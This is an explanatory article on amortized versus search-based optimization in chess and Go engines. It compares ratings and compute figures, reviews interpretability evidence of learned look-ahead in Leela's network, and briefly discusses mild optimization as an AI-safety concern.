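# Amortized Optimization: Compute Spent per Decision and Optimization Stored in Trained Weights

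## Searching for an answer and storing answers in a network

Amortized optimization means training a function, usually a neural network, on many problems of one kind so that it can give a good answer to a new problem in one step, using little compute and no new search. Chess programs use both this method and direct optimization, which finds an answer to the current problem by comparing candidates at the time of decision.

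*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

A search program finds a forced mate by listing White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, and White's answers to those, until it finds a line that ends in mate whatever Black does. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves on average, so a program that tried everything would examine about 27,000 lines at a depth of three half-moves and 24 million at a depth of five. Real engines skip many of these lines. Stockfish, the strongest engine according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), uses alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move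 worse than another it has already examined.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, contains a network that can solve the same puzzle in a single evaluation. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes in the board and outputs a probability for every legal move. Jenner and colleagues switched off the engine's search and kept only puzzles that the network solves without it, so the knight move comes from the network alone.

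Answers given without search become less reliable as the winning line gets longer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave checkmate puzzles to BT4, one of Leela's networks, without search. It solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of the mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of the mate-in-five puzzles. They also describe a position where the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and a queen move that mates immediately 28.8%. A search one half-move deep always finds that mate, because it plays out the queen move and sees that the game is over.

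### Policies, values and tree search

A forward pass is one evaluation of a network, from input to output. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. Leela's network is a policy because it maps a board position to a ranking of moves. A value is a number for how good a situation is. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measure value as the estimated chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, and distinguish the value of a position from the value of playing a particular move in it.

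Tree search explores possible continuations and compares them before choosing. Leela's full engine runs Monte Carlo tree search, in the version used by DeepMind's game program AlphaZero. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the policy ranks highly and that have scored well so far, until it reaches a position outside the tree. The value network scores that position, and the program averages the score into every move along the path. After a few hundred simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. Such an engine is a hybrid because the search is direct optimization, while training produced both the policy that guides the search and the value network that lets it score a line without playing it to the end.

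Ruoss and colleagues timed one Leela network with and without search. It took an average of 4.3 milliseconds per move using the policy alone and 116.1 milliseconds with 400 simulations. The two settings differ in per-decision compute, the computation a system performs between receiving an input and giving its answer. The size of the difference depends on whether it is measured in simulations or time, since 400 simulations took only 27 times as long as the policy alone.

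The search did buy strength. In their tournament the policy alone earned a rating of 2292 Elo and the full engine 2858. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts results. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent can expect a share of the points equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points predicts about 91%, and the 566 points between the two versions of Leela predict about 96%. Ratings mean something only within the pool of players who earned them, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing their tournament figures with ratings from the chess website Lichess.

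### One problem at a time, or all of them at once

Beren Millidge wrote *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* as part of the work of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post takes the distinction between direct and amortized optimization from statistics and applies it to AI agents. Millidge expects the two kinds of optimizer to differ in safety. A direct optimizer works out its response during each decision. If it searches a tree of moves, it builds the tree then and can keep extending it as long as time and computing power last. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from problems to solutions, and it handles a new problem by generalizing from the solutions it trained on.

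Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the mathematics. Let $c$ be the context, meaning the particulars of one problem, such as a chess position. Let $z$ be a candidate answer and $J(z; c)$ the cost of giving that answer in that context. Direct optimization solves

$$z^*(c) \in \arg\min_z J(z; c),$$

and for a new context the whole minimization starts again. Amortized optimization chooses the weights $\theta$ of a network $\pi_\theta$ that takes a context and returns an answer:

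$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)} \big[ J(\pi_\theta(c); c) \big].$$

$p(c)$ is the distribution of contexts the system should handle, and the expectation is the average of $J$ over that distribution. The minimization is now over weights and happens during training. At decision time the system only evaluates $\pi_{\theta^*}(c)$. Amos writes mainly about continuous answers, such as the torque to apply at each robot joint, but the same two lines also describe choosing from a list of chess moves if $J$ is the chance of failing to win.

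Amos works out an extreme case in which the two objectives coincide. Suppose $p(c)$ puts all its probability on one context, and the network ignores its input and outputs its own parameters. Training by gradient descent is then ordinary gradient descent on that one problem. With many contexts, each step that would have improved a single answer instead updates weights that all the contexts share.

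Sharing has a price. In any one context the network's answer costs at least as much as the best answer, so the same holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\min_z J(z; c)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J(\pi_\theta(c); c)\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is the amortization gap, which *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes as the loss from fitting one function to every case instead of optimizing each case separately. The left-hand side assumes a perfect search, but real searches stop early. A trained network may well do better than a short search because its weights carry information from other problems. Amos raises this possibility for problems where a standard solver does poorly when it starts from scratch.

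Millidge adds that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would reach the best answer, while an amortized one would reach only the best guess that its data support. That is right for a network trained on a fixed set of solutions. However, a sufficiently flexible network trained on $J$ itself could in principle match the direct optimizer, at least for contexts that $p(c)$ covers.

### Distillation: training on the results of a search

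The network can be trained by scoring its answers with $J$, or by first solving many problems and then training it to match the solutions, minimizing the average of $\lVert z^*(c) - \pi_\theta(c) \rVert^2$. The second method is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a process that uses more compute. Amos recommends it for turning known solutions into a faster model, but names two weaknesses. The loss measures distance from the known solution regardless of how much the error affects $J$, and the method can fail when a problem has several equally good solutions.

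To distill Stockfish into a neural network, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor running without a break. In a position with 30 legal moves, Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to choose a move this way, so labelling the data took roughly as much search as choosing 530 million moves. That search counts toward the network's training compute, which is the computation spent producing the weights, including any searches or teacher models that generated the training data.

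The network could only learn what the labels contained, and Ruoss and colleagues had labeled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. In one game, a small version of their network passed over a mate in three and played a move leading to a mate in five, because both moves fell in the top band of values. Because such a program has no memory of its previous move, it may switch between winning plans and sometimes fails to win. To address this, they called Stockfish again when the top five moves all looked winning.

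Their main network also shows that the two kinds of optimization are not sharply separated. It scores one move at a time, so the program runs a forward pass for each legal move and plays the move with the highest score. The program therefore still compares candidates when it decides, though very briefly. Amos instead distinguishes fully amortized models, which never use $J$ after training, from semi-amortized models, which use it while answering, typically over several steps.

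### Where the word comes from

Amortizing a cost means spreading it out, as a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it will run. Amos traces the technical use of the term to variational inference, a statistical method for estimating the hidden causes of an observation. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes how, without amortization, a statistician fits an approximate probability distribution to one observation and has to start over for the next. Amortized inference trains one network that takes any observation and outputs the fitted distribution, for instance as the mean and variance of a bell curve. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines the term more broadly, as using earlier solutions or other precomputation to solve later problems faster.

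A trained network can be much faster than a solver. Amos compared the two on a batch of 1,024 inference problems for a model of handwritten digits. The network took 0.4 milliseconds, while the solver, starting from scratch, took 8 seconds to reach the same quality.

The term "amortized" is now used beyond statistics. Millidge counts essentially all supervised learning as amortized, since a trained classifier maps an image to a label without solving a new optimization problem. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, methods that learn a policy or a value function are amortized, and methods that plan at each step are direct. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, extend the idea to language models that pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. The model takes the examples as input and its weights stay fixed, whereas standard practice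 would be to run a training procedure on them. In this case, earlier training has amortized the learning process itself.

### Mild optimization

Some AI safety researchers want to limit how hard a system optimizes, so it matters to them where the computation behind a decision took place. They worry about systems that optimize a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The harder a system optimizes the score, the more likely it is to find an extreme case where a high score doesn't match what people want.

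Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed this, under the name mild optimization, as one of eight problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A mild optimizer pursues its goal well enough without pushing for the extreme optimum. Their example is a system instructed to make 1,000 paperclips and no more. Even with this modest target, the system can keep using resources to become more certain that the count is right and its sensors have no faults. They want a system that would "not try so hard". They observed that many systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder.

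Satisficing, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested, does not solve the problem, because an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold can still accept an extreme one. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan passes. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions. It needs a starting distribution over actions that is safe to sample from but contains enough solutions near the top, and such a distribution is hard to define. A quantilizer also limits only how selective the agent is, not how much computation it uses to rank the actions.

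A more direct approach would penalize optimization itself, as statisticians penalize a model for fitting its data too closely. This penalty needs an effort measure, a number meant to represent how much optimization or computation an agent put into a decision, but Taylor and colleagues noted that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization". Some later proposals penalize the agent for the computation it uses.

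Counting only the agent's own work leaves a loophole. The reference page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent whose task is to paint one car pink. The agent might build a second, far more powerful optimizer to do the job. If building it were easy, the agent's own effort would be small, so the page proposes counting the second optimizer's power against the agent. A trained network raises a similar difficulty, except that the heavy computation happened before the agent made any decision.

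Per-decision compute is the obvious candidate for a measure of effort. Taylor and colleagues note that makers of computer games already limit it by restricting how deep their programs search, so that human players have a chance of winning. This works on an engine that owes its strength to search, but it can only weaken Leela so far. With search switched off, Leela's policy still plays at 2292 Elo using 4.3 milliseconds a move, because the computation that produced this strength was done in training, before the game began.

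Must a measure of effort include the computation used to train the weights? If so, how much of that computation should be assigned to each decision, when the same weights may be used to make millions of them?

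## Go and chess networks that play without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, started from random weights and learned entirely from its own searches, without human games. It used a tree search to choose every move of its practice games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports how much the program practised and how well its network plays without search.

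### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each of 362 moves, one for each point on the board plus passing. The number $v$, between −1 and 1, estimates whether the player to move will win.

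The search then improves on $\mathbf{p}$. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have taken it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term starts high for moves with a high $P$ and shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search soon stops choosing moves with poor results. After 1,600 simulations, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves of a practice game, it picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

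When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the network's value estimate towards the result of the game, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term amortizes the search by pulling the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts. Suppose the network gives a move 5%, but the search finds good positions after it and makes half its visits there. Training then pushes the 5% towards 50%. The next search in a similar position starts with the higher probability and can use its simulations to look further down that line.

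The network therefore learns from a teacher that improves along with it. To keep a bad update from spoiling the data, the program tests a new version of the network after every 1,000 training steps. The new version plays 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. It must win more than 55% of them to replace that version in generating the practice games.

DeepMind ran this loop twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

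A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero's network learned them only late in training, perhaps because the outcome can depend on a single stone far from where the sequence begins.

### About nine trillion evaluations

These figures allow a rough estimate of the search behind the 40-day network. Silver and colleagues do not give the average length of a game. If it was 200 moves, and each simulation evaluated one position, then self-play used

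$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \approx 9.3 \times 10^{12}$$

evaluations, or about 9 trillion. An average of 150 moves would make it 7 trillion. The true number is probably somewhat lower for a given length of game, since the program kept the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next and stored positions it had already evaluated. The test matches between versions add only about 4%, at 400 games for each of some 3,100 versions.

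Adjusting the weights took far less computation than searching. The 40-day run made 3.1 million updates with 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion in total. Self-play evaluated about 1,500 positions for each one used in an update. Updating on a position takes a few times as much computation as evaluating it, so search made up well over 99% of the training compute. Silver and colleagues reported that one search took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, a single machine would have needed about 74 years to choose all the self-play moves.

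The trained network can choose a move with one evaluation. Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament where it always played the move with the highest probability, and it earned a rating of 3,055 Elo. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, earned 3,144 while searching for 5 seconds a move on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Fan would win only about 63% of the points in a match between the two, but a measure of effort based on compute per decision would rate them far apart.

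AlphaGo Fan combined search with trained networks, one of which had learned from expert human games. The comparison is therefore between older, weaker networks with a great deal of search and a newer network with none.

With 5 seconds of search on four of Google's AI chips, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, which is 2,130 points above its network alone. Under the Elo formula, a player with that lead would lose about one game in 200,000. That is too rare to check by playing, but search clearly made the program stronger. Nine trillion evaluations during training did not make search unnecessary, because each improvement in the network also improved the search built on it.

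*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo, a later open-source Go program, plays without search at the strength of a top-100 European professional. The researchers trained opponents to exploit that network. The first ones tricked KataGo into passing too early, which can end the game, but this stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. Another opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, winning all 1,000 games against the network alone. That strategy also works when KataGo searches a lot. The search scores positions with the same network, so it probably cannot correct an error that the network makes at every position along a line of play.

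### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues released their 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations as a chess dataset called ChessBench. They distilled it into their main network, which has 270 million parameters, by training for 2.67 passes over the data on 128 of Google's AI chips. Stockfish, the teacher, did not change during training, so the network had a fixed target.

Memorized positions cannot explain much of the result. In the test set of ordinary games, 14.7% of the positions also occurred in the training data, and most of those were from the opening. In the second test set, of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions occurred in the training data.

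Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament among their network, AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish, with and without search:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy alone | 1777 | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero | Value of each legal move | 1992 | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 293 ms |
| Leela | Policy alone | 2292 | 4.3 ms |
| Leela | Value of each legal move | 2418 | 117 ms |
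| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 116 ms |
| ChessBench network | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms of search per legal move | 2711 | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s of search per position | 2935 | 1,501 ms |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Time per move predicts these differences poorly. Leela took 117 milliseconds to compare the values of the legal moves and 116 to run 400 simulations, yet the search was 440 points stronger. Comparing values was slow because Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the moves one at a time.

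Stockfish's strength also depended on how it divided its time. As the teacher, it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including moves it would normally discard at once. It was 224 points stronger when it could divide the same total time, 1.5 seconds, freely among the moves. The network learned from the weaker setup, which produces a value for every move.

### More than one pass per move

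The ChessBench network scores one move at a time, so the program needs about 30 forward passes to choose a move in a typical position, rather than the single pass people often describe. It still does not search in the usual sense, since it never examines the opponent's replies.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network that needs only one pass per move. It learned to predict Stockfish's best move directly, a method called behavioral cloning. They compared it with the network that scores each legal move, using small versions with 9 million parameters each. When both learned from the same games, the move-scoring network was 492 Elo points stronger. Much of that lead came from having about 30 times as many training examples, because each position gave it one example per legal move. With equal numbers of examples, the lead shrank to 252 points.

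They suspect that the rest of the gap comes from information that cloning discards, since a label that names only the best move does not record whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost a queen. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. Leela's policy is consistent with that explanation, since it learns from the visit counts of a search and reaches an Elo of 2292 in a single pass. Leela also differs in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training targets.

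### Why the same network has ratings of 2895 and 2299

On Lichess, the ChessBench network reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site. In 228 games played mostly against bots, it reached 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap but did not test which matters most.

Humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not share a scale. A player rated 2299 against bots could be much stronger than one rated 2299 against humans. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. Resignations help a network that sometimes fails to finish off a won game, because it doesn't have to play the game out.

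The network's mistakes may also hurt its results more against bots. Ruoss and colleagues asked chess masters to review its games. The masters found that it plays aggressively and chooses moves that set opponents hard problems, even when those moves are not objectively best. This style works well against humans. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop, and its opponent then won the bishop with a simple pawn advance.

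In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Apart from online blitz, they found only Lin and colleagues' five-game exhibition, in which BT4, the Leela network from the mate puzzles described earlier, beat a player rated about 2100 by 5–0. For comparisons with other engines, the better number is 2299, which Ruoss and colleagues used to fix the scale of their tournament.

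### What distillation lost

The network is rated 412 points below its teacher and would score about 9% in a match against it. It solves 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the teacher. Because a single missed tactic can lose a game, it matters that the network fails about one puzzle in 22 while the teacher fails one in 500.

The network also loses points by switching between winning plans. Each extra move adds a small chance of a blunder, so it can draw or even lose a game it had nearly won. In its rated games, the program used Stockfish to settle such positions, so it did not play entirely without search.

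A related weakness is that the network cannot detect repetition, because its input is only the current board. A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, so Ruoss and colleagues added a check that treats a move as a draw if it would repeat a position for the third time. The program still cannot detect a forced repetition several moves ahead.

The stored skill also depends on the kinds of positions used in training. Fischer random chess has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against bots in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random. In terms of Amos's equation, the shuffled openings lie outside $p(c)$, the distribution over which training minimized the average cost.

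Giving the teacher more time to search made little difference to small networks. When Ruoss and colleagues raised Stockfish's time from 50 to 500 milliseconds per label, puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%, with slightly higher figures at intermediate settings. At that size, the network's capacity to learn limited its accuracy.

Ratings rose with network size, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. The last doubling in size added 40 points. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need about ten more doublings, to nearly 300 billion parameters, to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

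### The strongest searchless engines

The developers of Leela Chess Zero replied to the first version of this work within weeks. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested their networks on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. The policy of their BT4 network solved more puzzles with one pass per position than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network did by scoring every move.

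Playing strength followed the same pattern. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, and then Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, measured networks of the Leela type on a scale that keeps the ChessBench network at 2299. They also counted arithmetic operations per move:

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
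| ChessBench network | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 427 billion |
| CF-240M (2024) | Policy alone | 2347 | 12.8 billion |
| CF-240M (2024) | Value of each legal move | 2385 | 256 billion |
| Leela-CF (2026) | Policy alone | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF (2026) | Value of each legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |

The counts assume 20 legal moves per position. Ruoss and colleagues estimate 30, which would raise the count by 50% for every method that scores each move.

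Leela-CF's policy is 75 points stronger than the ChessBench network and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Much of the reduction comes from needing one pass instead of twenty. The rest comes from the network's design, which treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and learns which squares are relevant to each other. A bishop's square can therefore use information from the far end of a diagonal as easily as from a neighbouring square. The ChessBench network reads the board as one long line of symbols, in which opposite corners are as far apart as possible.

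A network that uses little compute per move can still depend on a large amount of earlier search. Monroe and Chalmers trained CF-240M on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move. At about 200 positions per game, generating those games took some 60 trillion evaluations. Training used at most 15 billion of the 100 billion positions, so the searches that directly supplied its move targets took at most about 9 trillion evaluations, close to the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Neither total includes the computation that produced the earlier network.

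Without search, Leela-CF is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Leela-CF rates 2466 when it chooses moves by value, and AlphaZero rated 2470 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The ratings come from different tournaments but are anchored to the same reference player, and Leela-CF's has a margin of error of 36 points. Monroe and Chalmers put one evaluation of AlphaZero's network at 1.77 billion operations, so its 400 simulations used about 700 billion operations per move, compared with 152 billion for Leela-CF.

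In some positions, a single pass does better than a search of billions of positions. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but could set up a fortress, a defensive formation that the stronger side cannot break. CF-240M assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing move and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the position as clearly winning for itself. The game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show the network's strengths, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

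How much the gap has closed depends on which search-based engine is used for comparison. The best searchless rating was 412 Elo points below that of the engine that labelled ChessBench and is now 245 below, a reduction of about 40%. A player 245 points behind has an expected score of about 20%, compared with 9% for a player 412 points behind.

Engines that search have also improved. Monroe and colleagues cite a gain of about 46 points from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17, and the Stockfish team reports further gains of up to 46 points for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19. These gains could total as much as 136 points, compared with 167 for the searchless networks since ChessBench. The tests used different conditions, so the total is only a rough estimate, but the gap between searchless networks and the best current engine has probably changed little. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training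 Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. Those ratings come from a different pool of players and cannot be compared with 2466.

Chess engines that search are improving partly because their networks are getting better. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with Leela-CF, the engine gained more than 100 points. Stockfish also benefits from Leela's networks. It scores positions with a small, fast network and can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Its developers trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored.

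Progress in play without search seems to have slowed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, the project still sends a BT4 network to engine competitions, and BT4 was already its newest network in the comparison of February 2024. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) reports that each time the project tried to train BT4 further by returning it to the self-play loop, the network only regained its previous strength.

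Miłosz and colleagues tried a different kind of training on the same network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374. They argue that copying a search is not the best preparation for playing without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the move that wins most often when no search will follow. The training games also come from players who search, and a network playing alone makes other mistakes and reaches other positions. They therefore had BT4 play itself using single passes and rewarded moves that improved its estimated chance of winning. To stop it from settling on a few favourite lines, they added the penalty

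$$\sum_a q_0(a)\,\log\frac{q_0(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $q_0(a)$ is the probability that the original policy gives to move $a$ and $q(a)$ the probability that the policy in training gives to it. The penalty grows without limit if the new policy drops a move that the original considered promising.

After 2,000 updates, accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, but playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points and scored 361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that even this gain is partly luck, because it is the largest from the many settings they tried.

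A copy of the network trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its Elo rating was 258 points lower. Puzzle accuracy is a proxy for playing well, and here optimizing the proxy made the network play worse. A likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning tactic, while most positions in a game do not.

Long forced lines remain the main weakness of networks that play without search. The original BT4 solved 58.0% of mates in exactly five moves, lower than Lin and colleagues found on a different selection of puzzles. In 71% of the puzzles that BT4 failed, the correct move was its second choice, so a search that compared only its top two moves would at least have considered it.

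## Look-ahead inside trained networks: Leela and Sokoban agents

Memorized positions explain little of how well searchless chess networks play. A network could still choose moves from patterns in the current position, without looking ahead. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is often well placed, and favour such moves without working out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network also represents later moves while it chooses the current one.

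In the puzzle described earlier, White's knight goes to g6, Black replies, and a rook mates on h4 with the third move. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4.

### Tracing future moves in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since these may not require look-ahead. They also removed puzzles that the full network failed to solve, because the researchers would not have known which line of play to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

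Leela's network is a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. At every layer it holds a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Activation patching tests whether one square's activations matter. The researchers run the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece missing. They then rerun the puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the network's preference for the right move drops sharply, that square held information the choice depended on. The researchers picked alterations that changed Leela's output a lot and a weaker network's output very little, so that simple pattern matching would probably not be enough to detect the difference.

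They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

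A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much one takes in from the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, head L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the one weight for that transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

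Other heads have weights that resemble the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They took the piece that would make the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This should keep the network from using what the piece could do from that square. The blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

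They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the square where the third move would end in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the patching results show that information stored on this square affects the network's choice of move.

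The evidence applies best to sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually because it captures the piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play in each position. They call this look-ahead and use "search" only for comparing several lines, which they did not test.

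### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. A probe's accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still higher than on a random network.

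Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. The head also responded when this pattern came two moves later in the line, and in that case it carried information back from the fifth move's square. This suggests that training produced a procedure the network can reuse at different depths, at least for this type of sequence. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in other lines.

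To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third move of one line would end often made the network more likely to start the other line. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the choice between them.

Lin and colleagues approximated BT4's layers with many small components, most of which respond to something recognizable, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They then traced which components supported each candidate move and found further evidence that the computations for different moves run largely in parallel. Their analysis also suggests that BT4 did not clearly prefer the mate in one described earlier because it gave too much weight to a defence involving the pawn on g2, which favoured the more cautious pawn capture.

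This still falls short of alpha-beta search, which depends on checking the opponent's replies. In the Leela network, patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect in either study, unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. Cruz did find some information about those moves using probes, so the network may use it in ways that patching one square at a time doesn't detect. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

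### When later layers override the solution

A network can also find the right move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer of the same Leela network into its output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. The network played at 1670 Elo when stopped after the second-to-last layer and at 2268 after the last. Yet in many puzzles an earlier layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not. Using selection rules close to those of the original study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

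They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that compared the estimates after those two moves would nearly always have picked the right one.

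Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They tested this by shifting the activations at a late layer in a direction that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Part of this gain may come from bolder play, since the shifted network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so the same change could easily make the network worse in ordinary games.

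Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The training targets would therefore have favored the correct move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The failure is therefore a drawback of amortization. A preference for safety that works on most training positions carries over to rare ones where it is wrong, and a new search corrects it.

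### A network that learned to plan without a search to copy

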